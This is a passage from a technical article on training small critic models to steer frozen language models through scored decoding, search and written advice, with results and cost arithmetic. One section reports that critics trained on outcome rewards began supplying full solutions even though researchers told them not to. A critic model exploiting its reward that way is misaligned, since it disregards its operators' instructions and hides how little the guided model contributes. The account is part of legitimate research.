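If the model's answers differ from the examples in some obvious way, such as layout, the critic can get a low loss by learning only that difference. Sun and colleagues therefore train in rounds. In each round, the guided model writes new answers, feedback sorts them into good and bad, and the critic trains on the updated sets. As guidance improves, the bad answers become harder to tell from the good ones. The feedback can come from known solutions, people or a stronger language model such as GPT-4, so the method can work without known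 solutions.

The program produces an answer with beam search, which develops several partial answers at once. If it keeps two partial answers and samples five next sentences for each, the critic scores all ten extended answers and the program continues with the best two. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring answer.

The sentence search relies on the critic's scores for unfinished answers, but the training loss compares only complete ones. Rashid and colleagues proved for reward models that such a loss leaves the scores of unfinished answers undetermined. The problem may be less severe when the critic scores whole sentences rather than single tokens. The search also needs the service to continue partial answers. If a model doesn't support this, it is safer to use the critic to rank complete answers.

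Sun and colleagues report improvements of up to 6.77% over the frozen models across three datasets. The gain is modest, but their critic is tiny, and with GPT-3.5 it had only text to work with.

### Value-Guided Search for long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so one early mistake can waste a lot of computation. Value-Guided Search, by Wang and colleagues, uses a critic to drop poor blocks of reasoning as the model writes. The critic trained on more than 30 billion tokens of data from about 45,000 maths problems with answers that a program could check. It learned to predict the success of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the results below come from guiding that same model.

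If the program keeps only the best block at each step, all the candidates share one prefix, so a subtle error in it affects them all. Wang and colleagues use beam search instead. With a budget of four, the model writes four first blocks and the program keeps the best two. The model then writes two continuations of each, making four candidates again. For larger budgets, the program splits the samples among several independent searches so that one misleading score can't affect every search.

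The search ends with several complete solutions, and the program combines them in a weighted vote. It adds up the critic's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose eight solutions end as follows:

| Final answer | Critic's scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 |

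Best-of-N would return 7, a simple majority vote 15, and the weighted vote 12. Earlier search methods usually returned the highest-scoring solution, but the weighted vote worked much better in these experiments. It uses agreement among solutions and is less sensitive to a single overrated one.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from four American school competitions. A single attempt by the frozen model was right 19.4% of the time. The next table shows average accuracy with a budget of 256 solutions per problem. (The paper's abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7% result, but its results table gives 256.) The last two critics in the table are larger models trained to judge individual steps.

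| Critic | Vote over complete solutions | Block search, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 39.7 | |
| Wang and colleagues' critic, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, 1.5B, same data | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from sampling many solutions and taking a majority vote, which needs no critic. The critic adds 6.0 points, or about seven problems out of 120. Of these, 3.5 points come from weighting the vote and 2.5 from searching in blocks. The reported uncertainties are 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the evidence that the search adds to the benefit of weighting is fairly weak. The gains also vary between competitions. Compared with the majority vote, the full method raised accuracy from 24.3% to 32.8% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, but only from 71.0% to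 72.0% on the 2024 AIME.

The comparison at 256 solutions gives both methods nearly equal compute, because the critic runs only at the end of each block and adds well under 1% to the compute needed to generate the text. Wang and colleagues also found that the search reached the majority vote's accuracy with less compute. Their comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini is less even, because o3-mini's score of 41.0% came from one attempt per problem.

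The full search needs a model whose reasoning the program can read, cut and continue, which in practice usually means one with downloadable weights. The weighted vote needs only complete solutions, so it would also work with text-only access. But Wang and colleagues' critic read the whole chain of reasoning. If a service hides that reasoning, a critic would have to judge each solution by the final write-up alone.

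## How is a critic trained to steer by writing advice?

Developers train a critic that writes advice mostly by trial and error. The critic writes a piece of advice, the frozen model acts on it, and a test or a judge scores the result. Training then changes the critic's weights to make advice more likely when the result scored well. Many methods begin with supervised training on example critiques, because an untrained critic's comments are often useless or harmful.

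Write $s$ for everything the critic reads, $c$ for its advice and $y$ for what the frozen model then produces. Training maximises the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s,\, c)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the critic and θ stands for its weights. The gradient is the average of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(c \mid s)$, which contains the critic's own probabilities and a score for the frozen model's output, but nothing from inside the frozen model. Text-only access is therefore enough for training as well as for use.

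### The group-relative update

The raw reward is a poor guide to the quality of advice. On an easy task almost any advice leads to success, and on a hard one almost all of it leads to failure. Most of the methods below therefore use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several pieces of advice on the same input. Each piece gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

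$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose a critic writes four pieces of advice for the reply about the late parcel, and a judge scores each resulting reply 1 if it is polite and 0 if it isn't.

| Advice | Outcome | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Open with an apology." | 1 | +1 |
| "Keep it to one line." | 0 | −1 |
| "State the delay and stop." | 0 | −1 |
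| "Say when it will arrive and apologise." | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. The update makes every token in the first and last pieces of advice more likely and every token in the other two less likely. If only the first piece had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

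If all four outcomes are the same, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group. Larger groups make this less likely. When one piece of advice in five leads to success, a group of four has mixed outcomes 59% of the time, and a group of sixteen has them 97% of the time. Polezhaev and colleagues use groups of sixteen and replace any group whose outcomes are all the same with newly sampled ones.

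A single outcome is also a noisy measure of advice. If one piece of advice would succeed 60% of the time and another 40%, trying each once puts the worse piece ahead 16% of the time and ties them 48% of the time. GRPO limits each update to keep noisy outcomes from changing the critic too much. In Polezhaev and colleagues' settings, training stops raising a token's probability after a good outcome once it is 28% higher than when the critic wrote the advice, and stops lowering it after a bad outcome once it is 20% lower. Some methods add a KL penalty, which here measures how far the critic has moved from its own starting point, not how far its advice has shifted the frozen model's outputs.

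### Critics that ask for a revision

The earliest of these critics commented on a frozen model's finished answer, which the model then revised. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters to improve the answers of GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger. It first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques, then trained it using PPO with a reward for how closely the revised answer matched a reference answer.

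Their test on sorting words into alphabetical order shows why the second stage matters. The example critiques described errors that the researchers had put into sorted lists by dropping, repeating or moving words, but GPT-3 makes other mistakes. It sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first, but only 38.9% were correct after it revised them using the supervised critic's comments. Reinforcement learning raised this to 66.1%. The fixed instruction "Improve the answer." did almost as well, at 65.9%, while accurate critiques generated along with the errors reached 75.9%. On everyday plans, such as how to put soap in a dishwasher, the trained critic raised a word-overlap score from 19.4 to 22.1, compared with 40.7 for critiques written by people. Reinforcement learning had mostly repaired the damage done by supervised training, and better critiques could have helped GPT-3 much more.

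Code offers a more reliable reward, because the revised program can be run against tests. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in a method called CTRL. The frozen model is Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and the critic starts as a copy of it. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions, and a verdict on whether the program is correct. In the first stage, the model writes critiques after seeing the test results, and the critic is fine-tuned to write the same critiques without seeing them. In the second stage, GRPO trains the critic with a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. PPO had proved unstable, because the extra network it trains to predict rewards gave noisy estimates of a critique's quality.

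The next table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt | 7.88 | | |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After the supervised stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

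Supervised training led the critic to fix more faulty programs, but it also broke correct ones more often, by the same amount. Reinforcement learning then cut these breakages by more than two thirds. GPT-4o's comments repaired slightly more programs than CTRL's, so CTRL's lead comes entirely from breaking fewer correct programs. The trained critic reached 11.76% without test results, the same score the untrained critic reached with them. The gains were smaller on easier problems. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, one round of critique raised the score only from 77.83% to 78.84%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.61% of revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of first attempts.

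### Learning to judge before learning to help

If comments on a correct answer can ruin it, a critic has to learn when not to comment. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a reward based only on the revised answer doesn't teach this well. They trained critics on GSM8K with several such rewards and tracked how often each critic correctly judged the first answer.

Rewarding the critic for a correct revision made it too cautious, so it learned to preserve correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Rewarding the change in correctness between the two attempts had the same effect, as expected, because the critique can't influence the first attempt. Subtracting that attempt's score therefore lowers the reward for every critique in the comparison by the same amount.

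The researchers also tried giving the critic 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive. To see how it could, suppose 60 of 100 first answers are correct. A critic that approves every answer scores 12 points and leaves 60 correct. If a critic that objects to every answer gets 30% of the wrong ones fixed and 30% of the right ones spoiled, it scores 20.4 points but leaves only 54 correct.

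Critique-RL separates the two skills. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 if not, and no revision takes place. In the second, it earns 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a KL penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on the MATH competition problems, with the critic built from the same base model as the frozen model. The CTRL row is the Critique-RL researchers' own version of that method, trained on maths.

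| Critic | 3B model: solved | 3B: verdict correct | 7B model: solved | 7B: verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | | 45.7 | |
| Supervised only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

Verdicts improved by about 14 points over CTRL, but the share of problems solved rose by only 2.5 and 4.5 points. Much of the total gain came from supervised training. The order of the stages seems to matter less than the reward for verdicts. On the 3B model, skipping the first stage but keeping that reward in the second lowered the result by one point, to 47.6%, though the paper gives no error bars.

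Before freezing the model used in these experiments, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 examples of revising an answer in line with a critique. The gains may be smaller for a model without this training.

### Advice before the first attempt

A critic can also give advice before the frozen model has written anything. In what Asawa and colleagues call the two-step design, the critic reads the task and writes advice, and then the frozen model answers. In their three-step design, the frozen model makes a first attempt, the critic comments on it, and the model revises. The three-step design needs an extra call to the frozen model, but the critic's job is easier because it only has to check an attempt. On longer tasks, the critic writes new advice at intervals (every five actions in their case). All versions train the critic with GRPO, using the task's own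 reward and no example critiques.

The table shows results with the frozen models used in training. The critics were small Qwen models.

| Task | Frozen model | Alone | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax calculations, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang to English, similarity to a reference translation | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software issues, % solved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
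| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The tax result rests on 25 test cases, so the 12-point gain is a difference of three tax returns. The translation result is stronger. Kalamang is a language with very little written material, and the trained critic closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o mini and a human expert, who scored 51.6. This was possible because training on 200 sentences had stored knowledge of the language in the critic's weights, which its advice could pass on to GPT-4o mini. GEPA, a method that searches for one better fixed prompt, did not meaningfully improve the score (33.0) with the same number of reward evaluations.

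On software issues, the aim was to save steps. An unsolved issue earned nothing, and a solved one earned

$$R = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - \text{steps}}{40}$$

so a fix in 10 steps was worth 0.875 and one in 30 steps 0.625. An untrained critic that had simply been told to be efficient saved steps by giving up some solutions, and training restored them. The advice itself became shorter and more concrete. For one issue, the untrained critic wrote a long guess at the fix with sample code, while the trained critic gave a single command that searched the code for the relevant word.

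The clearest successes involve facts that the frozen model can't know. In one experiment, five named people wanted reviews of different lengths, from 10 to 1,000 words, but the prompt didn't include their preferences. A review of the right length received a reward of 1, and one twice as long as requested received 0.5. One of the five, Matei, wanted 10 words. Before training, the critic said Matei liked detailed reviews of 500 to 600 words, and after training it advised 8 to 10. The average reward reached 0.94. With 100 people and fewer examples of each, it was 0.85, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o mini alone and 0.63 when the prompt listed everyone's preferences. The critic had in effect stored each person's preferred length in its weights, and it gave the frozen model only the relevant one.

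The researchers told the critic to think about length. Without this hint, it reached only 0.75 after the usual five passes through the training data, but it caught up after twenty.

A critic can instead write one prompt for a whole task. *RLPE* (2026) uses GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model that reads ten records of another model's attempts and writes a new prompt for that model. The reward depends on how well the prompt works. The prompt can then be used without the critic, but it isn't tailored to each case, and that tailoring made the difference in the experiment with 100 people.

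### Comparing advice from the middle of a task

When a critic speaks several times during a task, a single reward at the end covers all of its advice. Polezhaev and colleagues avoid this problem in their method, Caddie, by comparing different pieces of advice at one point in the same attempt:

1. The frozen agent works on a task up to a randomly chosen step, between the first and the tenth for questions.
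2. The critic reads the whole history and writes 16 separate critiques.
3. The program makes 16 copies of the situation and adds one critique to each.
4. The frozen agent finishes the task once from each copy, without further advice.
5. Each critique earns 1 if its copy succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the group-relative update changes the critic.

Everything before the critique is identical, so differences in outcome come only from the advice and from chance in the continuation. A critique in the wrong format earns −1, and the program doesn't run a continuation. Running each critique five times instead of once smoothed the training curve but led to a similar final result, so the researchers kept to one. The program must restore the same situation many times, which is easy when the agent searches a fixed set of documents but harder when it edits files or deals with outside services.

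Polezhaev and colleagues also tried comparing advice with no advice at all, which did well early in training but later fell behind. They suggest this is because the comparison also encourages mediocre advice. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time without help, 40% with mediocre advice and 60% with good advice. Both kinds beat no advice, so the update pushes the critic towards both. If each piece of advice is instead compared with the average of a group containing equal numbers of each kind, mediocre advice is below average and the update discourages it. They tested on only 20 tasks, too few to settle whether this explanation is right.

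The critic and the frozen agent in the main test were both Qwen3-4B. MuSiQue consists of questions that require facts from several passages, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based world. The table shows success rates in per cent, and a separate critic was trained for each column.

| Critic | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56 | 10.38 | 23.79 |
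| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25 | 16.06 | 20.24 |
| Kimi K3, not trained as a critic | 29.13 | 19.19 | 30.22 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.88 | 21.13 | 49.72 |

Success more than doubled in the first and last columns, where the small trained critic also far outperformed Kimi K3, a much larger model that was only asked for advice. With Wikipedia search, the critic's lead over Kimi K3 is within the margin of error. Training on the outcome evidently teaches a critic something that general ability doesn't provide, but the benefit varies widely, even between two versions of the same questions.

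In these tests, the agent could call the critic as a tool up to three times, whenever it chose. When Asawa and colleagues tried the same arrangement, leading models hardly ever called the tool. Polezhaev and colleagues strongly encourage calls in their prompts. In one, they describe the critic as a very important tool and suggest using it at least once per question. Timing made a large difference in a separate run with supplied passages and one critique at a fixed step, where success was 17.75% with the critique at step three and 33.69% at step five. Letting the agent choose avoids having to find the right step for every task, though a well-chosen fixed step sometimes did better.

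### Which piece of advice made the difference?

AdviSD, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, addresses the same problem without restoring situations or running extra continuations. It keeps the ordinary group-relative update and adds corrections to particular pieces of advice. After an imperfect attempt, another model reads the record and proposes what the critic should have said at certain points. A copy of the critic that has seen this feedback then acts as a teacher, and the critic learns to give similar advice without seeing the feedback.

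Some of these corrections would change nothing, like the detailed advice about the flight search. To filter them out, the program has the critic compute the probability of the frozen model's actual response, with and without the advice in the input. It uses the critic's probabilities because the frozen model's are hidden. If the critic gives the response's tokens an average probability of 0.6 with the advice and 0.3 without, the advice probably influenced the response. If the two figures are nearly equal, it probably didn't, and the program drops the correction. The program sets the cut-off by measuring how much advice written for unrelated tasks changes the critic's probabilities.

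The critic can also give no advice. The filter can't detect missing advice, so the program keeps every correction to a case where the critic gave none.

With Gemini and Claude as the frozen models, AdviSD beat a critic trained on outcomes alone by 4.2 to 6.4 points on a benchmark of multi-step tool use. It also beat a version of itself that kept the same number of corrections but chose them at random, by 2.5 to 4.9 points across two benchmarks, so a good part of the gain comes from choosing the right corrections.

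Open-ended writing has no pass-or-fail test, so it is harder to tell whether a critique helped. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it names a real weakness, the writing model follows it, and the revision improves in that respect. A general improvement isn't enough, because the model might have made it without the critique. The same reward could be used to train a critic for a frozen model, although the writing model in this paper isn't frozen.

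### Learning from a stronger critic

Running thousands of long tasks to the end is slow, so some researchers train critics on good examples instead. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 comment on the work of coding agents every few steps, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the comments. They kept comments from failed tasks too, because failures are often due to the agent rather than the critic.

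After this stage, only 29% of the small critic's comments were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of the teacher's. A second stage therefore used direct preference optimisation (DPO). The small critic wrote ten critiques of the same situation, and Claude picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair. It scores a critique by how much more likely the critic has become to write it since the first stage. The table shows the percentage of the 500 real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified that were solved with the 4-billion-parameter critic.

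| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 |

Both training stages helped every agent. The figures are slightly inflated, because the paper reports the better of two advice frequencies for each entry, chosen on the test problems. Claude, the teacher, was still a much better critic than the one trained from it, and Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the problems with Claude's advice.

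*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) points out that imitation rewards a critic for agreeing with the annotator, whether or not the guidance helps the agent. That paper trains its critic first on examples and then on outcomes with GRPO. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) uses only supervised learning, but builds the examples from the frozen model's own results by comparing alternative runs on each training question. Outcomes alone often didn't identify a best run. On BIRD, a set of database questions, two or more alternatives were correct for 52% of the training questions and none were correct for 41%, so a language model had to choose in most cases. GRPO, by contrast, learns nothing from a group whose outcomes are all the same.

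### When the critic solves the problem itself

The reward for a good outcome doesn't distinguish advice from an answer. If the critic writes out a full, correct solution and the frozen model copies it, the reward is 1, the most any hint can earn. Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on step-by-step maths problems and found that, after a few hundred training steps, the critics increasingly supplied solutions that the frozen model only had to follow.

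Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one maths problem, and the program runs many times with each one. Two are hints that lead to success 70% of the time. One is a correct full solution, which always succeeds, and one is a wrong full solution, which always fails. The mean is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.27 for each hint, +1.09 for the correct solution and −1.63 for the wrong one. Training therefore pushes the critic most strongly towards the correct solution and away from the wrong one, as it would if the goal were to train a model to solve maths problems.

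Whether solving takes over depends on how well the critic can solve the problems. When the frozen model always copies, the average reward for full solutions equals the critic's success rate. In the example that rate is 50%, so hints still get a higher average reward, and the combined update from the two solutions discourages solving. Once the critic can solve more than 70% of such problems, or can tell which ones it will get right, solving gets the higher reward. The danger is therefore greatest when the critic is nearly as capable as the frozen model, or when a small model could learn to solve the problems with enough practice. The score may still be higher, but the frozen model contributes little to it, and the critic may have learned nothing that would help a different model.

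Tasks that require new information partway through offer some protection, because the critic can't write out a search result it hasn't seen. But in one of Polezhaev and colleagues' examples, the critic tells the agent to give a particular paper title as its final answer, and in another it dictates a function call for returning an item to a shop. The researchers had instructed the critics not to complete the task, but the reward didn't penalize them for doing so.

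Gandhi and colleagues found that when Claude gave detailed critiques, more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final code came straight from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks. When they asked Claude for high-level guidance only, this happened in one task. Copying worked well with a critic this strong. Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the issues with detailed critiques and 26.8% with high-level ones. With an 8-billion-parameter critic, the order reversed. The agent solved 13.8% of the issues when the critic was trained on high-level critiques and 12.6% when it was trained on detailed ones. The difference is only six issues out of 500, but it fits the idea that the larger model should write the code when the critic is small.

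### When the critic has nothing to add

A critic weaker than the frozen model can help only if it knows something the model doesn't. Asawa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems, and found no significant improvement after 20 passes through the training data. They conclude that such models already know math so well that the critic can't learn anything useful to tell them. Having the critic give solutions instead of advice would not have helped either, unless it had become better at math than GPT-4o mini.

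Critique-RL's gain of about 12 points on the same kind of problem shows that advice can help even when a model knows the subject. Its frozen models were smaller, solved fewer than half of the problems alone, and had been trained to use critiques. Its critics were also rewarded for spotting mistakes. A model can know the mathematics and still overlook its own slip, so a critic can help by checking the work even if it adds no new knowledge. Asawa and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, so their experiment doesn't show whether rewarding the critic for correct verdicts would also have helped GPT-4o mini.

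## What does a critic cost in compute and storage compared with fine-tuning?

A small critic takes less compute to train than a large model, but guidance adds computation to every answer, while a fine-tuned model runs at the same speed as the frozen model. Fine-tuning therefore uses less compute in total once the operator generates enough text. Critics take far less storage than full fine-tuned copies, but not clearly less than LoRA adapters.

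### Storing a hundred tasks

At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB of storage. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each of 100 tasks would take 14 TB. Keeping one frozen copy and adding a 1-billion-parameter critic for each task would take 340 GB.

LoRA leaves each large weight matrix $W$ as it is, trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA$$

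If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ weights. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 262,000. Adapting every matrix in the layers of a model shaped like Llama 3 70B takes about 207 million weights, or 0.41 GB per task.

| What the company stores | Size |
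|---|---|
| 100 fine-tuned copies | 14,000 GB |
| Frozen model and 100 separate 1B critics | 340 GB |
| Frozen model and 100 rank-16 adapters | 181 GB |
| Frozen model, one 1B model and 100 adapters that turn it into critics | 144 GB |

The last row is possible because critics can share weights too. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* trains each critic as a LoRA adapter with a new output layer, which takes only about 0.02 GB for a 1B model. If a provider hosts the frozen model, the company has to store only the critics.

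### Running many adapters on one model

A server can handle requests for different tasks in the same batch. At each matrix, it computes $Wx$ for all the requests together, reading $W$ from memory only once, then adds $B_i A_i x$ for each request, using the adapter for that request's task. The adapters add about 0.3% to the arithmetic, but the slowdown can be greater because a GPU handles many small multiplications less efficiently than one large one.

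Memory is rarely an obstacle at this scale. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their critics on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Such a machine could hold the 70B model and all 100 adapters with about 460 GB to spare. The server would use most of that space to store calculations for texts in progress. With thousands of tasks, the server can keep idle adapters in ordinary memory. Copying one to a GPU at 25 GB per second takes about 16 milliseconds.

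An operator with a single task can permanently add the adapter's update $BA$ to the model's weights $W$. The adapted model then takes exactly as much compute to run as the original, but it has to be stored as a full copy. Separate critics can't process requests for different tasks in one batch, because each critic has its own weights. A server with requests for 100 tasks would have to run 100 small models, unless the critics are adapters on one shared model.

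### The arithmetic of guided decoding

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, so its cost per token is roughly proportional to its size. Let $m$ be the frozen model's cost per token, $n$ the critic's, and $k$ the number of candidate tokens the critic scores at each position. Han and colleagues give the cost of a guided token as $m + kn$. Dividing by the frozen model's own cost gives

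$$\text{relative cost} = 1 + \frac{kn}{m}$$

| Frozen model | Critic | 20 candidates scored separately | Whole vocabulary in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1B | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| 70B | 7B | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 7B | 1B | 3.9 | 1.14 |
| 7B | 7B | 21 | 2 |

With 20 candidates, a 1B critic adds 29% to the compute needed to run a 70B model, while a 7B model with a 7B critic needs 21 times as much compute as it would alone. The formula assumes that the critic stores its calculations for the prefix. If it recomputed a 500-token prefix for each candidate, it would process about 10,000 tokens at that position instead of 20.

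Best-of-N generates and scores N complete answers, so its relative compute is $N(1 + n/m)$. Han and colleagues say their method, VAS, needs at least six times fewer operations than best-of-128. That fits a critic as large as the frozen model if we leave out scoring the 128 answers, since 128/21 is about 6.1. Including the scoring doubles the ratio to about twelve. With a 1B critic for the same 7B frozen model, the ratio would be about 38, but the smaller critic steered less well in their tests.

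### Why 21 times the arithmetic need not mean 21 times the wait

A GPU has to read all of a model's weights from memory to generate each token. At 3 TB per second, this takes about 5 milliseconds for a 7B model, much longer than the arithmetic. Reading a 7B critic's weights takes about another 5 milliseconds, but the critic can score all 20 candidates in that one read. A single user therefore waits roughly twice as long for each token, even though the arithmetic rises 21-fold.

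The extra arithmetic matters more on a busy server, which reads the weights once for many users' requests. With enough requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and scoring 20 candidates for one user leaves less capacity for the others.

A critic that scores the whole vocabulary can also save time because it needs only the prefix, so it can run on a second GPU at the same time as the frozen model. A critic that scores a shortlist has to wait until the frozen model has produced the candidates.

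The critic and the frozen model must both be loaded in memory at once. A 1B critic adds 2 GB to the 140 GB needed for a 70B model's weights, while a critic as large as the frozen model doubles the memory needed for weights. The critic also needs memory for the calculations it stores for each text.

When the frozen model runs on a hosted service, the requests to it can cost more than the critic. Han and colleagues guided GPT-3.5 by requesting probabilities for one token at a time. For a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, a program that resends the growing text with each request sends about 105,000 input tokens, compared with 200 for a single ordinary request. If each request takes a fifth of a second, the answer takes a minute. Discounts for repeated input reduce the bill, but the user still waits for 300 requests to run one after another.

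### Measured speeds

Rashid and colleagues timed several methods on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, using a frozen model and critics with 1 billion parameters each. FaRMA's critic scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, while the critics in ARGS and CD score ten candidates, each in a separate call. CARDS resamples short segments until a reward model accepts them.

| Method | Frozen-model calls per summary | Critic calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries |
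|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided or fine-tuned | | | 2 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 |
| CD | 60 | 603 | 29 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 |

FaRMA was about six times faster than ARGS but took two and a half times as long as a fine-tuned model. On dialogue, using a critic half the size of the frozen model cut FaRMA's time from 5 minutes to 3. The unguided model took 2 minutes. The smaller critic also lowered the average reward from 1.80 to 1.41.

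Raising the acceptance threshold in CARDS can improve quality but takes more time. On summaries, a threshold four times higher increased the average reward from 1.73 to 2.60 and the time from 17 minutes to 78. On dialogue, the highest threshold took 110 minutes and gave a lower reward than a threshold half as high, which took 50 minutes.

Xu and colleagues found that ARGS was almost as fast as GenARM, their own one-pass method. With a 7B frozen model and a 7B critic on one GPU, generating 128 tokens took 7.7 seconds with ARGS and 7.3 with GenARM. The two papers probably disagree because they ran ARGS differently. Scoring ten candidates in separate calls to a critic takes about ten times as long as scoring one, but scoring all ten in a single batch takes little longer than scoring one. Published timings therefore depend partly on the quality of the code, so a slow result doesn't prove that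 a shortlist method has to be slow.

Looking further ahead is slow even with efficient code. In the same test, CARDS took 87 seconds, while Transfer-Q, which looks 20 tokens ahead for each of ten candidates, took 131 seconds.

### Several answers, or one answer with advice

Best-of-N suits a server with spare capacity, because the frozen model can write all N answers at the same time. The user waits about as long as the longest answer takes, plus the scoring. Total compute still grows with N. With a 1B critic and a 70B model, best-of-16 takes 16.2 times as much compute as one answer, while token-by-token guidance with 20 candidates takes 1.29 times as much. A service that bills per output token charges for all 16 answers.

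Written advice adds some reading for both models and some writing for the critic. If the prompt has $P$ tokens, the advice $A$ and the answer $T$, the cost relative to an unadvised answer is

$$1 + \frac{A}{P+T} + \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{P+A}{P+T}$$

The second term is the compute the frozen model uses to process the advice, and the third is the compute the critic uses. With a 1,000-token prompt, 100 tokens of advice, a 500-token answer, and a 7B critic for a 70B model, using the critic adds about 14% to the compute. The user also waits for the critic to finish before the answer starts.

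Giving advice on a first attempt takes more compute because the frozen model writes twice. In the same example, the total is 2.5 times the compute for a single answer if the model rereads everything, or 1.5 times if the server has stored its calculations for the prompt and first attempt.

For agents, a critic's advice can offset the compute it uses by shortening the task. With the efficiency critic trained by Asawa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro took 26.3 steps per software issue instead of 31.7, or 17% fewer. (The 24.6% reduction in their abstract is for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) The critic gives advice every five steps, so a small model wrote about six short pieces of advice per issue and saved more than five calls to a much larger model.

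### Calling the critic only at uncertain tokens

Many tokens leave little to decide, such as the second half of a long word. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* saves compute by calling the critic only where the frozen model is uncertain. Before each token, the program computes the entropy of the model's probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\,\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)$$

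Entropy is zero when one token is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 1.10 when three are. The program calls the critic if the entropy exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks. At that setting, the program would not call the critic for the even choice between "is" and "will" after "Your parcel".

The researchers also tried choosing tokens at random, by their position in the answer, and by how far back the model's attention reached. Choosing them by entropy gave the most reliable results. Steering only the first tokens worked nearly as well on harmful requests, where the uncertain tokens cluster near the start, but not on general instructions, where they are spread out.

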